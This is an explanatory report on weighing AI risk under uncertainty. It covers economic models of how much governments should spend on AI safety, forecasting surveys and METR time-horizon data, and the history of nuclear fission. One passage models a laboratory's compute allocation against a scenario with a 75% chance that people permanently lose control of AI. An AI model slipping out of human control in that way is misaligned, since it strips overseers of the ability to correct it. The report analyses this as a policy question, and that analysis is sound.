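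Specialists also have their own interests. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to embarrass the company, and a journalist whose pay depends on traffic has a reason to make each new model sound momentous. Readers should allow for this, but *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) found that many people don't. In its experiments, participants predicted how accurate others would be, combined conflicting answers from several peers, or decided how closely to look for themselves before hearing from a peer. In all these tasks, many ignored whether the others had any incentive to be accurate.

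In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. A chatbot can cut the time it takes to check the news to a couple of minutes, but when the news is about AI, the company that built the chatbot has a stake in what the summary says.

One precaution is to follow two sources with different incentives, such as a government institute and a journalist who has criticised it. Another is to look back once a year at the changes that turned out to matter and count how many the digest or the alerts reported in time. If the alerts caught fewer than six in ten, the person in the example would do better with the monthly digest.

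## Economic models of how much to spend on AI risk

A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has no experience from which to judge how much its spending would help. Economists have therefore built models in which they assume a level of risk, a value for the lives at stake and an effect of spending, and then calculate the best budget. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published the most direct attempt in 2025. In his model, the opportunity cost of safety is everything else people could have bought.

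### The value of a statistical life

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or look at what they already pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

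*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Estimates of the value of a life mostly come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, so this calculation applies them to a risk a hundred times as large.

### Jones's model

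A typical person divides their income between consumption and mitigation, meaning spending that lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income spent on mitigation, the person should raise s until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption. Jones rearranges this condition as

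s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000). Their product is 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

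The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Each year's worth of GDP spent would halve the removable risk that remains. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This is far above 1.8% because effectiveness on the curve is 0.275, not 0.01. The other two factors are lower than in the rough version, at 0.67% and about 102, partly because people have fewer years left to live by the time the danger arrives.

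| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future population the size of today's | 29.5 |

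In this model, optimal spending rises less than proportionally with risk, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last and takes away consumption that people value more. Quadrupling the risk from 0.5% to 2% multiplies optimal spending by only 2.8. More effective safety measures can also lower optimal spending, because people can get most of the benefit for less.

At low levels of risk, the best amount to spend can be zero. Jones gives an approximate test that multiplies three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the result is below 1, people should spend nothing. The baseline result is 3, but it falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%, and to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective. Just above the threshold, the best amount to spend rises much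 faster than the risk. Solving the same equation for a risk of 0.3% gives spending of about 2.7% of GDP, and increasing the risk by two-thirds, to 0.5%, triples that spending.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk from 0% to 2% and a removable share of that risk from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so 33% isn't the probability that safety spending would be wasted. A government that doesn't know which run resembles the real world also has to choose a single amount that does reasonably well across all of them, which may not be 8.1%.

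### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The annual figures seem too high, even on the model's own assumptions. In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, so spending on it over ten years should not exceed 6% of GDP a year. But the model gives 15.8% a year, which adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of the removable risk. Each person would give up about $134,000 over the decade for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

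The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but compares the benefit with only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the test result by ten, so the baseline scores 0.3 instead of 3 and the optimal level of spending is zero. The rough estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, and the averages from the simulations have the same problem.

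But early spending achieves very little on Jones's baseline curve. Spending 1% of US GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion, would lower the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. If returns are logarithmic instead, the first few billion dollars lower the risk far more than later billions do.

Suppose there is a 1% risk, and each doubling of spending removes a hundredth of it. Each doubling is then worth $1,000 per person, and the optimal total spending is $1,000 ÷ ln 2, or about $1,440 per person over the decade. This is 0.17% of GDP a year, or around $49 billion a year for the United States. Spending 1% of GDP a year would be justified only if each doubling removed about 6% of the risk. When each doubling removes a fixed share of the risk, twice the risk justifies twice the spending.

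### Other objections to the model

Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce AI risk. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an EA Forum post about Jones's paper ("ooms" are orders of magnitude), asked what Jones had assumed about this. The commenter also observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's model can't represent that possibility, because extra spending never increases the risk in it. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that it is unclear what the money would buy, and that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

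Money also takes time to spend well, but in the model people spend the same share of GDP every year from the start. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. If that sum doubled every year, it would take more than eleven years to reach $310 billion, longer than the decade in the baseline. A sudden increase would probably go mostly to higher pay for the few thousand people who already do the work.

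Jones supports his large figures by pointing out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents extinction also protects countries that spent nothing. Governments therefore have a reason to let others pay.

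Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer comparison. By a generous count, the United States has spent about $3 billion on it. Chevalier roughly estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million the model assigns to a life ten years from now. The comparison shows that governments have been willing to pay much less than the model implies, but not that they were right to pay so little. Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

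The model also leaves out most of AI's benefits, because it assumes that people will develop AI anyway. If safety measures delay AI, people may lose years of faster growth and better medicine. Jones used an earlier model to estimate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for such benefits. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the acceptable risk rose from 4% to 25% or more if AI also halved death rates. But the same benefits can strengthen the case for safety spending once AI is on its way, because longer and richer lives are more valuable. Valuing a life at $15 million raises the best level of spending in the 2025 model to 20.2% of GDP.

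*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a high risk of extinction can also make people care less about the future, which weakens their incentive to invest in prevention.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They think an argument based on trillions of future lives would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters wouldn't accept this. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what people today would pay for their own safety.

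They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 points. The rest of the calculation is:

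- 330 million people × 0.055% = 181,500 American lives saved on average.
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion, using the Department of Transportation's lowest value.
- $1.27 trillion discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

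The conclusion depends on the guess about effectiveness. If the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points, it would fail the first calculation. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. The two estimates cover different dangers, but the gap still shows why one can get almost any budget from this kind of model by changing the effectiveness figure, which nobody has measured.

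Most of the package isn't about AI either. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI spending achieved nothing. But if cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion for AI would break even on its own with about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

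### Several catastrophes at once

A government that assessed AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately could conclude that each justified a large budget, even if paying for all three wouldn't be sensible. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, explain why with an example. Two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at that later date. Welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a given loss of consumption reduces welfare more when people have less.

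| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other remained a threat, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best plan is to prevent only one, because after paying for the first project, people would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the second catastrophe, and preventing it costs 35%.

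Starting with the worst problem and working down the list isn't always best. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, there are three catastrophes, and the first is the best one to prevent if people can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent only the second and third.

They also applied the method to seven real dangers, using very rough figures and leaving out AI. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent five of them, but not climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, it should prevent climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, preventing all seven would be better than preventing none.

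These interactions matter when projects take up a large part of the economy. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) found that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. If AI safety took another 15.8% of GDP, a government would have to consider the two together. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of GDP a year, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well enough at that scale.

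### Compute inside a laboratory

AI companies face a similar choice with computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that initially uses 50% of its compute for research to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts. Gan assumes that if the laboratory keeps these shares, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

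A regulator wants more safety research, but won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The extra compute can come from either of the other two uses:

- **Customers.** They get less service during the 18 months, but new capabilities arrive on schedule.
- **Capability research.** Each new capability arrives later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. Customers wait longer for better AI, and for any compute that becomes available to them when the capability research is finished.

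In the baseline, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers. But the better source depends on how much compute customers can use after the 18 months. If they can immediately use all the compute that becomes free, they lose so much from the delay that it is better to take the compute from them. If they can't use any of it, it is better to take it from capability research. The better source changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute at that point.

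The timing of safety work also affects the risk. If the laboratory raises the safety share to about 15% throughout by reducing the share for customers, the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it uses most of the same budget in the early months, the risk falls to 51%, because what safety researchers learn early protects people for longer.

Gan's answer also depends on what share of its compute the laboratory already uses for capability research. When that share is large, giving up one percentage point causes little delay because it is a small part of the total used for that research. Above about 64%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use later. The accounts of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving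 paying customers. Gan cites this figure and favours slowing capability work to free compute for extra safety research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

The model has only one laboratory and represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on how long the regulator may delay any capability. It also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute. This use would be hard to check in practice, partly because some safety research also makes AI more capable.

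## Forecasts and surveys of how likely and how large AI's effects are

Applying the expected-impact rule requires estimates of how likely AI is to have a large effect and how large that effect would be, since nobody can measure either directly. Most of the available estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasts by people with a good record of predicting other things, or extrapolated trends. Median estimates of when AI will match or beat people at most work range from about 2033 to 2116.

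### Dates from AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median answer was 2047, but Sarma and colleagues report that researchers gave a median of 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour. Much of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Jobs consist of tasks, and although putting machines to work takes longer than building them, slow adoption alone can't easily explain so large a gap. A ministry that wanted a single date from this survey could therefore get either 2047 or 2116, depending on which question it used.

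Forecasts also vary with who is surveyed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median was 90% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. People who think AGI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it, so that group's median partly reflects who chose to go.

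Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI sooner than the researchers do. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its test for AGI is easier to pass than most.

### An expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent figures come from a panel that answers new questions about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One question asks how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which compares technologies by their effect on society. These are the average probabilities from April and May 2026, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update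 Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, or something smaller | 30% | 34.5% |

The top two levels roughly match the definition of transformative AI, so the experts give it about a 35% chance by 2040. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance by 2036. Both groups have raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by more.

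Calculating expected impact also requires deciding how much more a level 10 technology matters than a level 8 one. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 accounts for about 80% of the experts' expected impact, although they give it only an 11% chance. The total then depends mostly on a probability that nobody can check against past cases, so, like any noisy estimate, it needs heavy shrinking toward a prior. The scale also measures only the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good or bad. Among experts, 57.5% said AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

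The panel's forecasts for AGI look later. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times what a person costs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast for the year, assuming that happens, was 2050. Someone who gave both median answers would reach even odds on AGI in the late 2050s rather than in 2050, because they would also allow a 20% chance that it doesn't come this century.

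The same person would give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, well below the panel's 35% for an effect as large as agriculture's by 2040. Part of the difference arises because one figure combines medians and the other is an average. The two forecasts can also be consistent, since AI might change the world enormously while still being worse than a good lawyer at some parts of the job.

Even careful surveys can be misreported. In an early question to its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. It first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that 23% will choose "rapid" and nearly everybody else "moderate" thinks rapid progress is very unlikely. The institute corrected its text after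 readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Some of what surveys ask about can be measured. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks. Most of the tasks were in software, and all had answers that testers could check. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years.

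The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Because the horizons are growing so fast, an error of that size would shift any predicted date by only about four months. Changing the tasks affected the doubling time more. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

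Equal multiples in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since models passed half an hour.

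A more serious problem is that real work is messier than a test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer.

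Models' judgement is also lagging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but good taste in research questions is harder to reward because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth pursuing.

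AI has sped up AI research despite its weak judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that help from AI probably explained most of the change. METR saw internal data unavailable to outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

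### Forecasts that have come due

For much of the history of AI, forecasters' main mistake was optimism. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Funding and interest collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, in what researchers call AI winters. A ministry that had retrained its workforce based on his prediction would have wasted most of the money. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis which found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast, though the analysis had little data.

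Forecasters on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. Forecasters who keep moving a date in the same direction have probably been too slow to respond to the evidence.

The clearest recent surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. A quarter of them gave at least 81% by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, on September 8, 2026, within a year of the survey. If the chance were the same every year, 81% by 2040 would mean about 10% in the first year, and 30% would mean about 2%. So a solution this early was unlikely even on the optimists' forecast,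 though about five times as likely as on the pessimists'. One event can't show that either group is generally badly calibrated.

Forecasts of time horizons have erred in both directions:

- **Too slow.** In spring 2026, the expert panel's median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.
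- **Too fast.** ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an 8-hour horizon, at 50% success, by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than before, but not nearly that fast.
- **About right, then perhaps too fast.** In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March the best model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that the true figure in December would be over 100. METR's 27 hours in November is much closer to the original forecast, although the tasks have changed.

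Cotra's case is a warning about overcorrecting. The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the old test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so it was easy to mistake a noisy result for a change in the trend.

All these forecasts looked a few years ahead at most, or concerned a well-defined event. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI will transform society, and being good at short-range forecasts doesn't show that someone is good at long-range ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to discuss threats to humanity's survival. Sarma and colleagues report that after months of structured argument, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

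### From capability to economic growth

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: a capability first exists, companies and the public start using it widely, and it changes society in ways that show up in statistics. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known case that AI will matter a great deal, but over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when machines improve quickly. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings. AI doesn't need new wiring, though. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system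 could help companies reorganise around it. But reorganisation can still lag behind adoption, and a hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot this year may take ten more years to change how it treats patients.

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ far more than the dates do. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over a decade, because most of the tasks AI can reach are either low in value or hard to automate reliably. Other economists put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the high end, Anton Korinek has modelled a world after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, which would multiply it fivefold in ten years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

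Much of this range comes from assuming different kinds of AI, since Acemoglu was estimating what near-term systems would do and Korinek wasn't. To find out whether people still disagree when they picture the same AI, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three scenarios for 2030 and asked for growth forecasts in each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. These are the median forecasts of annual US growth in the late 2040s:

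| Group | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid | Typical range if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would be 27% larger than one growing at 2.5%. At 5.3%, it would be almost twice as large. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist. Officials who follow only benchmark results are therefore tracking the smaller source of uncertainty.

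The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3%, finished it. It took eight hours on average, so the famous economists mostly declined, and only two were in the final sample. Reweighting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but this can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a working day on questions about AI. The slow scenario has also dated quickly. It has AI in 2030 handling half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The models METR tests can already handle longer tasks than that on tidy test problems, though not necessarily in work for paying clients, and housework robots may be much further behind.

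Medians are also the wrong figures for the expected-impact rule, which needs an average that includes the extreme cases. When the team pooled the full range of answers, it capped forecasts at 10% growth so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. Some AI experts forecast growth well above that. The cap is a sensible way to summarise disagreement, but it removes the answers that would contribute most to an expected value. GDP also leaves out part of what people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in a later round of the expert panel thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

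The economic data available in early 2026 didn't show a transformation. US growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the previous five years. One study that Karger and colleagues cite found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Danish data showed a similar decline, but it wasn't linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Pay in the most exposed sectors hadn't fallen. These results are evidence against predictions of large effects by 2025, but they are consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion and the beginning of something faster, since both would produce weak and scattered effects at first.

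### Planning without a single date

A minister may want to pick whichever of these forecasts fits the budget. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because experts consider that possible too.

Ord recommends planning with the whole range of possible dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it a 10% chance of coming within 3 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 100. Even people known for expecting AI soon have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13%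 in the one after and 24% later.

A range like this changes how one values slow projects. Ord considered writing a book that would take about five years to have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no hurry. On Kokotajlo's figures, a training programme that starts to produce results only after the next presidential term keeps 37% of its value. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice, though someone who planned only for 2030 would drop it.

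Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while people who already specialise in AI risk may do too much and neglect work that needs five or more years. He wrote before METR published its November results, which are a reason to shift some probability towards earlier dates. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 40% instead of 20%, the book would keep 60% of its expected value, so even a large revision needn't overturn the plan.

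A wide range also favours measures that don't depend on present circumstances. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, the balance between the United States and China may have changed, and the public may feel far more strongly about AI. After most of those changes, inspectors trained to test any company's models would still be more useful than a deal with one company's current chief executive.

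Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts the way defence planners treat possible wars. Planners choose several scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out how they would respond without first agreeing on how likely each one is. This avoids false precision, but it still requires probabilities, because a ministry with ten analysts can't prepare for every plausible scenario and has to decide which to leave out.

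For that decision, an estimate of what the ministry's own work would change is more useful than a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that chance. It would be more useful to estimate how likely a serious AI accident would be by 2032 if the government trained 100 inspectors, and how likely if it didn't. The marginal-value rule uses the difference between these two estimates. It is hard to learn who is good at making them, because only one of the two futures happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which makes forecasts far cheaper, but researchers still have to find out how well these systems answer conditional questions.

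## Case histories of nuclear fission, nanotechnology and quantum computing

Past technologies offer some evidence on what early work achieves, because historians can compare what people did beforehand with how the technologies turned out. Nuclear fission went from a remote possibility to a bomb in under seven years. Molecular machines that build things atom by atom drew warnings around 2000 but still don't exist. Quantum computers able to break today's encryption don't exist either, but governments are already preparing for them.

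### Szilard's idea and Fermi's ten per cent

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read this in a London newspaper and was irritated. According to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. If an atom split by one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the process would multiply. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

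Nobody knew of an element that behaved this way, and Szilard's own candidate, beryllium, turned out not to. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, points out that the patent claimed only that if such a reaction existed, it could release a lot of energy. He thinks physicists had good reason in 1934 to treat Szilard as something of a crank. A year later Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists restrict who could see dangerous results. In a letter that Weart quotes in *Scientists with a secret*, he predicted that action would "appear to many people premature" until it was too late, a problem close to the Collingridge dilemma.

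On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. According to Anderson, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Berlin the next day. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal.

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, in case Germany built a bomb first. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to put this to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived there from Italy. The account of what followed comes from Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, recorded decades later. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it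 means that we may die of it".

The conversation must have taken place between 26 January 1939, when Fermi discussed the idea at a meeting in Washington, and 2 February, when Szilard wrote about it to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Nobody present disputed the figure. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They disagreed about which mistake would be worse, and a better forecast wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

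Improving the forecast took little money or time, though. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they gave him any money, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one, the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz, and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that fission releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed.

The next stage was harder. Natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction only if the product of three quantities was greater than 1, and physicists now know that this product can reach only about 1.1. The Columbia group could measure each quantity to within about 20%, so the product was uncertain by about 35%, and they could learn almost nothing from a result of 0.9 or 1.1. They had to measure the product directly by building room-sized stacks of graphite and uranium, which took tons of material. Szilard expected that somebody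 would gladly pay for it after the March experiment.

### Secrecy, $6,000 and a British report

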